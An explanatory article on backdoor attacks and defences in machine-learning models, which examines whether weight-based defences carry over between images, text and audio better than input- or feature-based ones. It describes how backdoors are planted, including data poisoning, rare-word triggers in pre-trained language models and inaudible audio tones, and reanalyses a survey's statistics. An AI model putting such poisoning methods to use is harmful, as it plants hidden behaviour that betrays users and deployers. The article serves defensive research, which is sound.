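# Do backdoor defences that work on model parameters carry over between data types better than defences that work on inputs or features?

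## Backdoors, the three places a defence can act, and what it means to carry over

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a pattern the attacker chooses, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd word in a paragraph. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one with no backdoor, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the danger for people who pay someone else to train a model or who download one ready-made.

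Researchers have since proposed many defences, which act on a model's input, its activations while it runs, or its weights. Models also differ in modality, the kind of data they take in. A road-sign classifier takes images and a review classifier takes text, and a defence that protects one may do nothing for the other. It is an open question whether defences that act on weights carry over between modalities better than the others.

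### How a backdoor gets in

The most studied way to plant a backdoor, according to Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, is to poison the training data. The attacker picks M of the N training pairs (x, y), each an input with its correct label. They add a trigger to each chosen input, so that x becomes T(x), and usually change its label to a target label. The ratio M/N is the poisoning rate. Training then proceeds as normal, adjusting the weights until the model's answers fit the labels. On the poisoned examples, the easy way to fit them is to respond to the trigger, since every input with the trigger has the target label. The untouched examples teach the normal task. Some attackers leave the labels unchanged (a clean-label attack), and others edit the weights directly.

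Gu and colleagues did this with road signs by adding a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs and relabelling the pictures as speed-limit signs. The resulting model classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered pictures. When they stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

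The same trick works on text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used meaningless words such as "cf" to make a model classify negative film reviews as positive. The model gave one review that called a film lifeless a 0.10% probability of being positive, which rose to 100% when "cf" was inserted. The attack poisons a pre-trained model, which the victim downloads and then fine-tunes (trains further) on other data. The inserted word has to be rare. A common word like "the" would set off the backdoor in ordinary reviews and reveal it. It would also appear often in clean fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning would overwrite the association.

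For audio, *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Xu and colleagues, 2021) mixed a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear, into one-second voice commands and relabelled them as "on". Poisoning less than 1% of the data was enough for a 100% success rate in the stronger set-ups. A digital recording needs more than 42,000 samples a second to hold such a tone, so the dataset was first resampled from 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz.

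Not every trigger is a small addition to a normal input, such as a sticker, a word or a tone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes image triggers that tint the whole picture, as a photo filter does. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists audio attacks in which the trigger is the acoustics of the room where the speaker stands. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and there are no labels to swap, the attacker can tamper with the reward. The TrojAI team rewarded an agent for walking into lava whenever five lava squares in its view formed a cross.

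### Where a defence can act

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers that come out are that layer's activations. Write h(x) for the activations of the last hidden layer, the model's features for input x. For a classifier, the output layer then gives

f(x) = softmax(W·h(x) + b)

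where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The matrix W has one row per class, and the row for "speed limit" sets how much each feature counts towards that answer. The parameters are W, b and all the weights inside h.

A backdoor works only if something in h responds to the yellow note and W turns that response into "speed limit". It therefore leaves a trace in the input, the features and the parameters. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, divides the field by these three places.

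An input-space defence examines, alters or reconstructs x. For the road sign, it might cover one patch of the picture at a time and watch for a sudden change of label. For the review, it might delete words in turn. For the voice command, it could remove the tone by resampling the recording to 16 kHz, a rate that cannot represent anything above 8 kHz. Checks like these need only black-box access, where the defender can submit inputs and read outputs.

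A feature-space defence examines or alters h(x), or the activations of an earlier layer. The defender might collect every input that the model labels "speed limit" and check whether the activations fall into two groups, with real speed-limit signs in one and stop signs with a note on them in the other. There is reason to expect such a split, because Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of one of their road-sign models that were active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. The same check can be applied to reviews labelled "positive" and commands labelled "on". The defender needs access to the activations while the model runs, and the collection must include some triggered inputs, because otherwise the neurons that respond to the trigger stay inactive.

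A parameter-space defence examines or alters the weights. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) examine only the weights of the final linear layer, W in the notation above, and use no training or test data. They found that the weights for the attacker's target class often stand out from those for the other classes. In the running example, that would be the row for "speed limit" or for "on". This is harder to apply to the review model, because it has only two classes and it is hard to say which of two rows stands out. Other parameter-space defences change the weights, either by fine-tuning on clean examples or by pruning, which deletes the neurons or channels that look responsible for the backdoor. All of these defences need access to the weights, which a customer using a model through a web service does not have.

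The three spaces do not correspond to three levels of access. Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known defences, uses trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that pushes other inputs into that class, and it flags the model if the patch for one class is suspiciously small. Abad and colleagues classify it as an input-space defence because it searches over inputs, but the search uses gradients computed through the weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do not count it as black-box, and only one of the 17 defences they compare works with black-box access.

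Defences that act in the same space can need different data. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs the same defences on image, text and audio models, lists what each one requires. Fine-tuning needs the model and a clean dataset. Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which removes channels whose output is unusually sensitive to small changes in their input, needs only the model. Both are parameter-space defences, but a defender with no trustworthy recordings could run only CLP, of the two, on a voice model. Some defences act in two spaces at once, so the families overlap.

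### Detection and removal

Defences differ in purpose as well as in where they act. Some detect whether a model has a backdoor, some detect whether a particular input carries a trigger, either in the training data or in live use, and others try to remove the backdoor while keeping the model usable. Of the 17 defences that Xu and colleagues compare, five detect backdoored models, three detect triggered inputs and nine try to remove backdoors. Each defence is listed in their table with only one of these purposes.

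Success at one defensive task is weak evidence of success at another. A detector that reads W can flag a road-sign model as probably backdoored without identifying which stop signs will trigger the backdoor. Removal is harder still, because the defender has to break the link between trigger and target without damaging the other functions of the same weights. Reese and colleagues, whose programme produced working detectors, call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can weaken a backdoor but cannot be certain that nothing remains. So even if weight analysis (detecting a backdoored model from statistics of its weights) worked on images, text and audio, that would not show that pruning does.

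A detection method that searches for triggers may find one in a model that nobody tampered with. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as treating grass as a sign of cows, and that an attacker can exploit these as if someone had planted them.

### Scoring a defence

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. If a tester puts notes on 200 stop signs and the model reads 180 of them as speed limits, the ASR is 90%. If a defence cuts the 180 to 10, the ASR falls to 5%. Testers leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, since a model should read a speed-limit sign as a speed limit with or without a backdoor. Clean models also misclassify some triggered inputs, so an ASR of zero is not quite the right target. When Kurita and colleagues inserted their trigger words into negative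 reviews, a clean model called 4.2% of them positive.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A model that gets 930 of 1,000 ordinary reviews right has a clean accuracy of 93%, and a defence should leave that figure roughly unchanged. Neither clean accuracy nor ASR means much without the other. Yu and colleagues pruned backdoored versions of BERT, a widely used language model, that sorted reviews into positive and negative. After pruning, the ASR was 0% against one attack, which looks like a success on its own, and 100% against another. Clean accuracy was 50.92% in both cases. A model that gave every review the same answer would score about that, and its ASR would depend only on which answer it gave.

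Detectors are usually measured by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean models score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not provide a threshold for separating clean models from backdoored ones, which matters a good deal when a detector is applied to a new kind of data.

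### What carrying over can mean

To say that a defence "works across modalities" is to make one of at least three claims, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest sense of carrying over is applicability, which means that someone can run the method on another data type with little change. Even this can fail. Yu and colleagues chose pruning for their benchmark partly because it seemed independent of the data type. But the pruning methods they used operate on batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside many image models, and BERT has none. Neural Cleanse constrains input size, so they could not use it on text and audio without modification.

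Recipe transfer is a stricter standard. It requires the same procedure to work well in each modality after being refitted or retuned there. This can take a lot of work even when the idea is sound. Reese and colleagues report that a technique stayed roughly the same from one domain to the next, but teams still needed significant effort to make it work in the new domain.

Detector transfer is the strongest claim: a defence fitted in one modality works in another without refitting.

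A hypothetical detector shows how much these can differ. It computes the geometric length of each row of W and divides the longest by the median. On road-sign models, this ratio is between 1.1 and 1.3 for clean models and between 1.8 and 2.2 for backdoored ones, so the designer flags anything above 1.5. The same code runs on voice-command models, because they also have a W. But clean voice models score 1.6 to 1.9 and backdoored ones 2.4 to 2.7, so the old cut-off flags every model. The detector is therefore applicable to audio but does not transfer to it. The recipe does transfer, because a new cut-off of 2.1 separates the two groups perfectly. The AUC on the voice models is 1.0 regardless of the cut-off, so a paper that reported only AUC could hide the fact that the detector needed a new one.

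The same code also runs on the two-class review models. If the two rows are about equally long in every model, the ratio is close to 1 with or without a backdoor, so the AUC is near 0.5 and no choice of cut-off helps. In that case, only the defence's applicability carries over.

The strongest claim means something slightly different for removal methods, because fine-tuning and pruning have to be redone for each model. The nearest equivalent is that the settings that removed the backdoor from the road-sign model, such as the learning rate and number of training steps or the fraction of channels pruned, would also have to remove the one in the voice model.

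## The survey count from which the claim comes

The claim that parameter-space defences carry over best rests on one small table in the November 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues. The survey covers 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at four security conferences (IEEE S&P, NDSS, ACM CCS and USENIX Security) and five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and CVPR). About three quarters of the papers it lists date from 2023 or later.

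The choice of venues biases the sample towards images. CVPR is a computer-vision conference, and none of the nine venues is devoted to language or speech, so a defence built only for text could enter the survey through fewer venues than one built only for images. Images are the most common data type in the surveyed papers. Text gets more attention from 2022 onwards, and other data types remain rare.

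For each defence, Abad and colleagues recorded whether it acts before, during or after training, and whether it works in input space, feature space or parameter space. A defence could have more than one label. They also recorded the datasets, models, attacks and rival defences used in its experiments. The table compares the space each defence works in with the number of modalities.

### From percentages to papers

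Abad and colleagues give percentages and column totals. The counts in brackets and the last column below are calculated from those figures and do not appear in the survey.

| Where the defence acts | One modality (140 papers) | More than one modality (20 papers) | Share of the family in more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | 48.6% (68) | 20% (4) | 4 of 72, or 5.6% |
| Feature space | 23.6% (33) | 15% (3) | 3 of 36, or 8.3% |
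| Parameter space | 44.3% (62) | 70% (14) | 14 of 76, or 18.4% |

The 70% figure means that 14 of the 20 multi-modality papers describe parameter-space defences. It does not mean that 70% of parameter-space defences work on several kinds of data. Of the 76 papers on parameter-space defences, 14 (18.4%) report tests on more than one kind of data, and the other 62 report tests on only one.

The percentages in each column add up to more than 100 because some papers have two labels. The 140 single-modality papers have 163 labels, and the 20 multi-modality papers have 21. If every paper has at least one label, exactly one of the 20 has two, so at least 13 of the 14 parameter-space defences in that column have no other label. This counts in favour of the claim, because mixed methods that also work on inputs or features add at most one to the 14.

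Abad and colleagues infer from the table that access to a model's parameters lets researchers develop defences that are "more broadly applicable across different types of data". The strongest version of the argument is causal. Every neural network has weights, whether it takes in pixels, words or sound, while someone who wants to alter an input first has to decide what a sensible alteration is for that kind of data. If working on weights avoids that decision, designers of parameter-space defences should find it easier to try a second modality, and more of them should do so. The counts fit that prediction, with 18.4% of the papers with a parameter label trying more than one modality, against 7.1% (6 of 84) of the papers without one.

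Abad and colleagues only suggest this, and they add that specialised defences are often more reliable in industry. Their own experiments used only images, so the inference depends entirely on the count.

### How strong the difference is

Parameter-space defences make up 76 of the 160 papers in the table. If a defence's space were unrelated to how many modalities it was tested on, the expected number of parameter-space papers among the 20 multi-modality papers would be 9.5. There are 14, so the finding depends on an excess of four or five papers.

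The odds that a parameter-space defence falls in the multi-modality column are 14 to 62, and for all other defences they are 6 to 78. The odds ratio is therefore

(14 × 78) / (6 × 62) ≈ 2.9

with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 8.1. That range runs from almost no difference to a very large one. A chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the two things were unrelated, gives 4.6. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the difference passes (p ≈ 0.03). With the usual continuity correction for small counts, the statistic drops to 3.7 and the difference narrowly fails (p ≈ 0.055).

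The result is close enough to the significance threshold that relabelling one paper could change it. If Abad and colleagues had labelled just one of the 14 as feature-space instead, the uncorrected statistic would be 3.0, well short of significance. If they had moved one paper the other way, it would be 6.6. The table also covers only 160 of the 183 papers, and the list of analysed papers includes one 2023 defence, Lockdown, twice. The repeated entry may just be a slip in the references. The 23 missing papers matter more, because if even one of them describes a multi-modality defence with no parameter label, the uncorrected statistic falls to 3.7. Bringing the two shares level would take 12 such papers, so the missing papers could easily weaken the evidence but are unlikely to reverse its direction.

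The table gives somewhat better support to a different claim, that researchers seldom test input-space defences outside one modality. Only 4 of 72 input-space defences are in the multi-modality column, against 16 of the 88 papers without an input label. The chi-square is 5.8, or 4.7 with continuity correction, and both values pass the 5% threshold. Feature-space defences do not differ detectably from the rest (3 of 36 against 17 of 124, a chi-square of 0.7). However, reporting the most striking contrast among three families calls for a stricter threshold than 5%, which makes even the input-space result borderline. If the table shows anything, it may be that input-space methods lag behind. This is a weaker conclusion than that parameter-space methods lead, since the table gives little basis for ranking them above feature-space methods.

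### What a test on two modalities establishes

Abad and colleagues describe the columns in two ways. In the caption, they write of defences that "can work" over one or several kinds of data, while in the text they write that parameter-space defences are "more frequently tested" on several. The second description is safer because a paper's experiments show only how a defence did on the data it was tested on, not how it would have done on other kinds.

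A team that tested its defence on images and text must have got it to run on both. The 14 parameter-space papers are therefore good evidence that their defences can be applied to the modalities tested, which is the weakest sense of carrying over. The same is true of the other six. If "broadly applicable" means only this, the claim by Abad and colleagues is fairly well supported.

Recipe transfer requires more, because the defence has to work well in each modality. A paper would go into the same cell of the table whether its method cut the ASR on text from 95% to 3% or to 60%. Researchers rarely publish a defence that fails in their own tests, so most of the 20 papers probably report some success in each modality, but the count does not show how much success or how much retuning it took. The table shows even less about detector transfer, because a team that fitted a new detector for each data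 type would also count as having tested several.

Success may also be hard to judge from the papers. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences report ASR, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Some of this gap is harmless, because a detector that doesn't change the model has no new clean accuracy to report, but omitting clean accuracy is a serious problem for removal methods, as the pruned BERT models showed. Only about 58% of the surveyed defences consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it.

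Even a good score in a well-reported test may not generalise. Yan, Mo and colleagues note in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that existing detectors are highly accurate on standard benchmarks, but nobody knows whether they reliably find backdoors in the wild. They examined this by varying how they planted the backdoors. Their concern arises within a single modality, and a paper that adds a benchmark for a second modality faces it on both benchmarks.

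The single-modality column is just as hard to interpret. Researchers often test only on images for reasons that have nothing to do with whether their method would work elsewhere. Most defence papers use three datasets, and the most common is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that nearly every rival method has also used. Adding another image dataset takes little work, but a voice model requires different training code, attacks and baselines. So the presence of 68 input-space papers and 62 parameter-space papers in that column is not evidence that their methods failed to carry over.

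Timing could also explain part of the difference. Researchers have tested on more types of data in recent years, so if parameter-space defences are newer on average than input-space ones, they would appear in the multi-modality column more often even if the space made no difference. The table pools all years, so it cannot rule this out.

It is also unclear what Abad and colleagues counted as more than one modality. Several defences in the survey are for models such as CLIP, which takes in pictures and captions together. Such a defence handles two kinds of data within one model, but it might not work for a model that takes in only text or only images. If Abad and colleagues counted papers like this among the 20, those papers are weak evidence that a method can move from one kind of model to another. The table does not identify the 20, and the published list of papers is arranged by year and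 venue. Abad and colleagues say their repository contains a file for further analysis, and checking each paper would do more to settle these doubts than any statistical test on the totals.

### Which space a defence belongs to

Changing one label can decide whether the result is significant, so the rule for assigning labels matters. Abad and colleagues give their labels for the 16 defences they selected for their own experiments, and three well-known ones show how much room for judgement the labelling leaves.

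NAD (neural attention distillation) removes a backdoor from a trained model. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original until patterns in its activations match those of the copy. This changes the original's weights, but Abad and colleagues label NAD as feature-space only, presumably because the training objective compares activations.

ABL (anti-backdoor learning) is for a defender who has to train on data that may be poisoned. A model tends to learn poisoned examples faster than ordinary ones, so ABL picks out the training examples whose loss (the measure of error that training reduces) falls unusually quickly, then trains the model to unlearn them. Abad and colleagues label it parameter-space only, although its first step is to sort the training data. ABL and NAD both retrain the weights using a signal from outside them, yet they are in different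 families.

Classifying Neural Cleanse as an input-space defence is also debatable, because its search relies on the weights. One could just as reasonably call it a test of the model, since it can flag a model as backdoored without the defender seeing a triggered input.

Abad and colleagues seem to label some defences by what they inspect and others by what they change. NAD's label follows the first rule, and ABL's is easier to explain by the second. Their name for the category varies in the same way. They call it the "inspection domain" when they list the defences in their experiments, the "action space" in their discussion and the "defense domain" in the table of modalities.

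If every defence that alters weights were counted as parameter-space, NAD and others like it would move into that family and the counts would change. Moving one single-modality paper there lowers the uncorrected chi-square only from 4.6 to 4.4, and moving four lowers it to 3.7. Moving a multi-modality paper there would instead strengthen the result, so without the paper-by-paper labels it is unclear whether a consistent rule would strengthen or weaken it.

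### Access to weights and the case of federated learning

The labels record which part of the system a defence operates on, but Abad and colleagues draw an inference about what the defender has access to. If access to the weights made a defence broadly applicable, many feature-space defences and some input-space ones, such as Neural Cleanse, should benefit too, because they also need that access. Testing the idea would require comparing defences that need the weights with defences that need only the model's outputs, and the table does not group them that way.

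Another possible explanation is the setting in which a defence operates. More than two dozen titles in the survey concern federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. A defender at the server cannot inspect that data, and will often look for the backdoor in the updates, for instance by checking whether one participant's update points in a different direction from the rest. That calculation is the same for photographs and text, so trying the defence on a second data type is comparatively easy.

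If many of the 14 are defences of this kind, the pattern in the table is real but less useful than it looks. These defences work by comparing many model updates, most of which must be clean, so they can't help someone who has downloaded a single voice model and has only its weights.

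## The case for parameter-space defences: methods that need not know the data type

Someone who has downloaded a single voice model needs a defence that works from its weights alone, or from its weights and a few trustworthy recordings. Several methods do this without referring explicitly to sound, so the same code could in principle read or edit a model that takes in road signs or film reviews. Yu and colleagues call three of them (fine-tuning, fine-pruning and CLP) "type-independent".

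### The argument from shared weights

The case for parameter-space defences needs the premise that planting a backdoor changes the weights in much the same way whatever the data type. Every network has weights, but that alone doesn't mean a defence will carry over between data types. Every stored input is an array of numbers, yet nobody expects a filter for road-sign photographs to work on film reviews, because the numbers mean different things. The weights of a voice model and a road-sign model likewise mean different things.

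There is good reason to expect parameter-space defences to carry over between data types. Image, text and audio classifiers mostly learn by the same procedure, gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. In every modality, an attacker who poisons the training data needs the network to learn that one small cue outweighs all the normal evidence for a different answer. To produce such a large effect from a small cue, the network needs some unusually large weights, or many slightly altered ones that add up. If these weight changes result from how gradient descent learns the cue, a defence that finds or erases them does not need to know whether the cue is a yellow square or a 21 kHz tone.

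The premise does not hold for every backdoor. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) excludes backdoors that an attacker builds into the architecture as an extra module, because its defence looks for a backdoor in the ordinary weights. Reese and colleagues call weight analysis generic across models and tasks, but add that how a backdoor shows up in the weights can vary with both the task and the architecture. How well the argument applies to each method therefore depends on what that method assumes about the data and the model.

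### Reading the last layer

The last-layer test by Fields and colleagues is the clearest case, because they derive the mark from the training rule itself. In the notation used earlier, h(x) is the list of features for input x, and W has one row of weights per class. When the model trains on x, row i changes by

ΔWᵢ = η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h(x)

where η is the step size, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i, and yᵢ is 1 if i is the label and 0 otherwise. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class. Fields and colleagues assume that the features come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so h(x) has no negative entries. Each row therefore gains weight on the features of its own class and loses weight on the features of the others.

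Poisoning changes this for one row. Suppose the model gives a stop sign a 10% probability of being a speed limit. If the sign is unmarked, the speed-limit row changes by −0.1η times the sign's features, such as its eight sides and red paint. If the sign has a yellow note and the attacker's label, the row changes by +0.9η times nearly the same features plus those of the note. An attacker who wants the trigger to work on any sign will poison examples from every class. The speed-limit row then receives positive contributions from every kind of sign, so its average weight should rise above that of the other rows.

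To decide whether a row stands out, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the largest and second-largest values by the range of all the values. Take a model with eight classes, and suppose that seven of the row sums run from 4.8 to 5.3 and the eighth is 8.1. (Sums and averages give the same result, because every row has the same number of weights.) Then

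Q = (8.1 − 5.3) / (8.1 − 4.8) = 2.8 / 3.3 ≈ 0.85

For eight rows, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the test flags this model. The outlying row probably corresponds to the target class. If the largest sum were 5.5, Q would be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the model would pass.

This calculation is not specific to images. Fields and colleagues also examined two speech-recognition models that other researchers had backdoored with a different attack, and the target row was a clear outlier in both. Two models are a small sample, but they are evidence that the same outlier can appear in models for another data type.

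The assumptions are more restrictive than they appear from the formula. The method cannot work on two-class models, such as the film-review classifier or a detector that sorts files into safe and malicious, because the gap between the two values is the whole range and Q equals 1 with or without a backdoor. The ReLU assumption also fails for BERT, whose standard classifier takes its final features from a function with outputs between −1 and 1. Adding positive multiples of such features can lower a row's sum as easily as raise it, so the derivation no longer predicts a large sum for the target row. Finally, an attacker who wants only stop signs misread will poison only stop signs, so the target row gains the features of just one extra class.

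Dixon's tabulated cut-offs require no other models, but Fields and colleagues also chose their own using 676 image models, 174 of them backdoored. For triggers made of a small coloured patch, a cut-off of 0.38 missed 2% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. For triggers that applied a photo filter to the whole picture, they lowered the cut-off to 0.3. They write that this missed 2% and wrongly flagged 9%, although their results table gives a miss rate of 16.3% at that false-alarm rate. A defender with one unfamiliar voice model could use Dixon's values but could not tune the cut-off this way.

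### Learning the mark from examples

A defender can also train a classifier to recognise the mark without first deriving what it should look like. Reese and colleagues describe one such pipeline from a TrojAI team. It reduces each layer's weights to summary statistics, such as the mean, extremes, skewness, several norms (measures of overall size) and the entropy of a histogram. It can also use the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labelled models which combinations of statistics go with a backdoor.

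The update rule above suggests why singular values might help. Every poisoned example pushes W in partly the same direction, linking the trigger's features to the target row, and many small pushes in one direction can add up to a large singular value. Suppose a layer has three singular values, all equal to 3. Its Frobenius norm is about 5.2, and its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is 3. If a backdoor raises one of the values to 6, the norm grows to about 7.3 and the stable rank falls to 1.5.

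An attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. This would fool a detector that looked for a large weight in a particular position, but it leaves means, norms and singular values unchanged.

Reese and colleagues call the pipeline data agnostic because it runs on weights alone. That is true when it inspects a model, but its classifier must first be trained on other models. If these all recognise road signs, the classifier learns how clean and backdoored road-sign models differ. It could then flag clean voice models just because their norms are larger.

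The obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier on a collection of clean and backdoored voice models, which requires somebody to decide what a trigger in sound might be, poison recordings with it and train the models. The defender therefore still needs to know the data type when building the reference set, though not when inspecting a model. If the only triggers in the collection are added tones, the classifier may not recognise a backdoor whose trigger is the echo of a room.

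Architecture also matters. Taking twenty statistics from each layer gives 200 numbers for a ten-layer model and 1,000 for a 50-layer model, and a classifier trained on 200 numbers can't simply accept 1,000. Reese and colleagues point out that larger models allow more statistics, so the classifier needs more reference models to avoid overfitting. The pipeline can also summarise each channel separately, which they consider especially useful in computer vision, where the channels may be the red, green and blue of a picture, but a text model has no colour channels. Another TrojAI method subtracts a reference model's weights and classifies the difference, which makes sense only if the two models have matching layers.

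The pipeline did well on most of the TrojAI task types, including text and malware, so its generality is practical as well as theoretical. The features and the type of classifier can stay the same across task types, but the reference models have to change.

### Pruning without data

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) removes backdoors without clean data or reference models. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) applies this idea to individual channels, the separate outputs of a layer. A trigger is a small change to the input with a large effect, so the channels that respond to it should be unusually sensitive. The paper reports a strong correlation between a channel's constant and how much the trigger changes the channel's activations, so CLP prunes the channels with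 high constants.

A defender can bound this sensitivity from the weights. Consider a channel that computes w·x + b at one position in its input. If x changes by δ, the output changes by w·δ, which can't be larger than the length of w times the length of δ. The length of w is therefore an upper bound on the sensitivity. With weights of 3 and 4 the bound is 5, so an input change of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5. A ReLU after the channel cannot increase this. Batch normalisation multiplies the output by γ/σ, where γ is a learned scale and σ is the typical spread of the channel's activations, recorded during training. The bound becomes

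|γ/σ| × ‖w‖

and the model file contains all three quantities.

The last step is to set a cut-off above which a channel counts as too sensitive and is removed. Typical values differ between layers, so a sensible cut-off is relative to the layer, for example its mean plus three standard deviations. Suppose 63 of a layer's 64 channels have a sensitivity bound of 1 and the last has a bound of 4. The mean is about 1.05 and the standard deviation 0.37, so the cut-off is 2.16 and only the last channel is removed. The rule works less well if the backdoor is spread over more channels. If eight of the 64 have a bound of 4, the cut-off rises to about 4.35 and none are removed.

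Of these methods, CLP has the strongest claim to work without knowing the data type, and *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* reports results on a par with the best defences that do use clean data. But CLP's bound depends on batch normalisation, which stores a fixed value for the spread, σ, in the model file. BERT, like many text models, uses layer normalisation instead, which recalculates σ for every input, so the bound can't be computed from the weights alone. A defender could drop the factor γ/σ and rank channels by ‖w‖, but that is a different test, and the original's success would be weak evidence that it works.

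CLP's premise that a small change in input has a large effect may also fit image triggers better than text triggers. A faint pattern on a photograph changes each pixel only a little. A text model turns each word into a list of numbers before its first layer, so inserting "cf" adds a completely new list and shifts every word after it. Because this change is large, a channel could respond strongly to the trigger without being unusually sensitive, though this would have to be tested.

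A low cut-off removes useful channels along with harmful ones, and a defender with no clean examples cannot measure the damage.

### Pruning and retraining with clean examples

Most removal methods require clean data. The simplest is fine-tuning on that data, usually with the original training loss. The clean examples don't reinforce the model's response to the trigger, so that response may fade.

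The backdoor may also survive fine-tuning on clean data. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean input passes back no gradient, the signal that determines how its weights change. A neuron that responds only to a yellow note on a sign would therefore keep its incoming weights largely intact, however long the defender fine-tuned the model on signs without the note.

In fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, the defender runs clean inputs through the model, removes the least active neurons, and then fine-tunes what is left. Fine-tuning repairs accidental damage from the pruning and can weaken a backdoor that shares neurons with the normal task. Like NAD, fine-pruning changes weights based on activations.

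Peng and colleagues tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 models with 5% of the clean training data. It reduced the attack success rate of a white-square trigger from 88.74% to 1.17%, but that of a faint cartoon picture mixed into the whole image only from 99.61% to 49.47%. Both attacks poisoned 5% of the data, so changing the trigger was enough to make the defence fail, even within one data type.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first train the model to do worse on clean examples, until its accuracy is close to guesswork. This damages the neurons that do the normal task and leaves the backdoor neurons mostly intact. They then try to restore the accuracy by adjusting only one multiplier between 0 and 1 for each filter (the group of weights that produces a channel). The filters that respond to the trigger tend to end up with multipliers near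 zero, and the method deletes them from the original model. For CIFAR-10, 500 clean images are enough. In one case, deleting 41 neurons cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.20% with no significant loss of clean accuracy.

None of the steps in fine-pruning are specific to images, but the defender needs labelled examples of the relevant data type. For a voice-command model, these are recordings that cover normal use, each labelled with the correct command. A neuron that stays inactive on 500 clear studio recordings might help the model recognise a strong accent, and fine-pruning could remove it as readily as one that responds to a trigger. The number of examples needed will depend on how varied the data are, and there is no reason to expect a number that works for small images to work for speech.

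The loss is a further obstacle, because for some models the defender would have to decide what to measure before the method could start. The instruction "increase the loss until accuracy is close to guesswork" is clear for a classifier with ten labelled classes. But a model that writes text has many acceptable answers to the same prompt, and an encoder that only produces features for other models has no accuracy of its own.

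### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Peng and colleagues try to remove this dependence on labels with a method they call Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), which they describe as operating "independently of data format".

TSC relies on the fact that reordering neurons does not change a network's behaviour. If the defender swaps neurons A and B in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. But the weights are now in a different order, so the model is at a different point in the space of possible weights. TSC also relies on mode connectivity, the finding that a curved path of low loss often connects two well-trained sets of weights.

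An earlier defence, mode connectivity repair (MCR), also looks for a clean model along such a path, for instance between the backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned copy. If these two models are close together and both respond to the trigger, the models between them usually respond to it too. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the cartoon-picture trigger still had an ASR of 99.01% after MCR. MCR needs no particular data format either, so a defence can be applicable to many data types and still fail to remove a backdoor.

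TSC puts the ends of the path further apart. It works in rounds, each with these steps:

1. Copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons so that, layer by layer, its activations on clean data line up as badly as possible with the original's. The copy still behaves identically, backdoor included.
2. Join the two models by a curve, θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₂ + t²θ₃, where θ₁ is the original, θ₃ is the copy and θ₂ is a set of weights that controls the bend. Train θ₂, and only θ₂, so that models along the curve do well on clean data.
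3. Take the model at t = 0.4. Its weights are 36% original, 48% θ₂ and 16% copy. It has a high loss on triggered inputs, but its clean accuracy has also suffered.
4. Reorder this model's neurons to match the original as closely as possible, train a second curve between the two on clean data, and again take the model at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the clean accuracy.
5. Fine-tune the result briefly and use it as the starting point for the next round.

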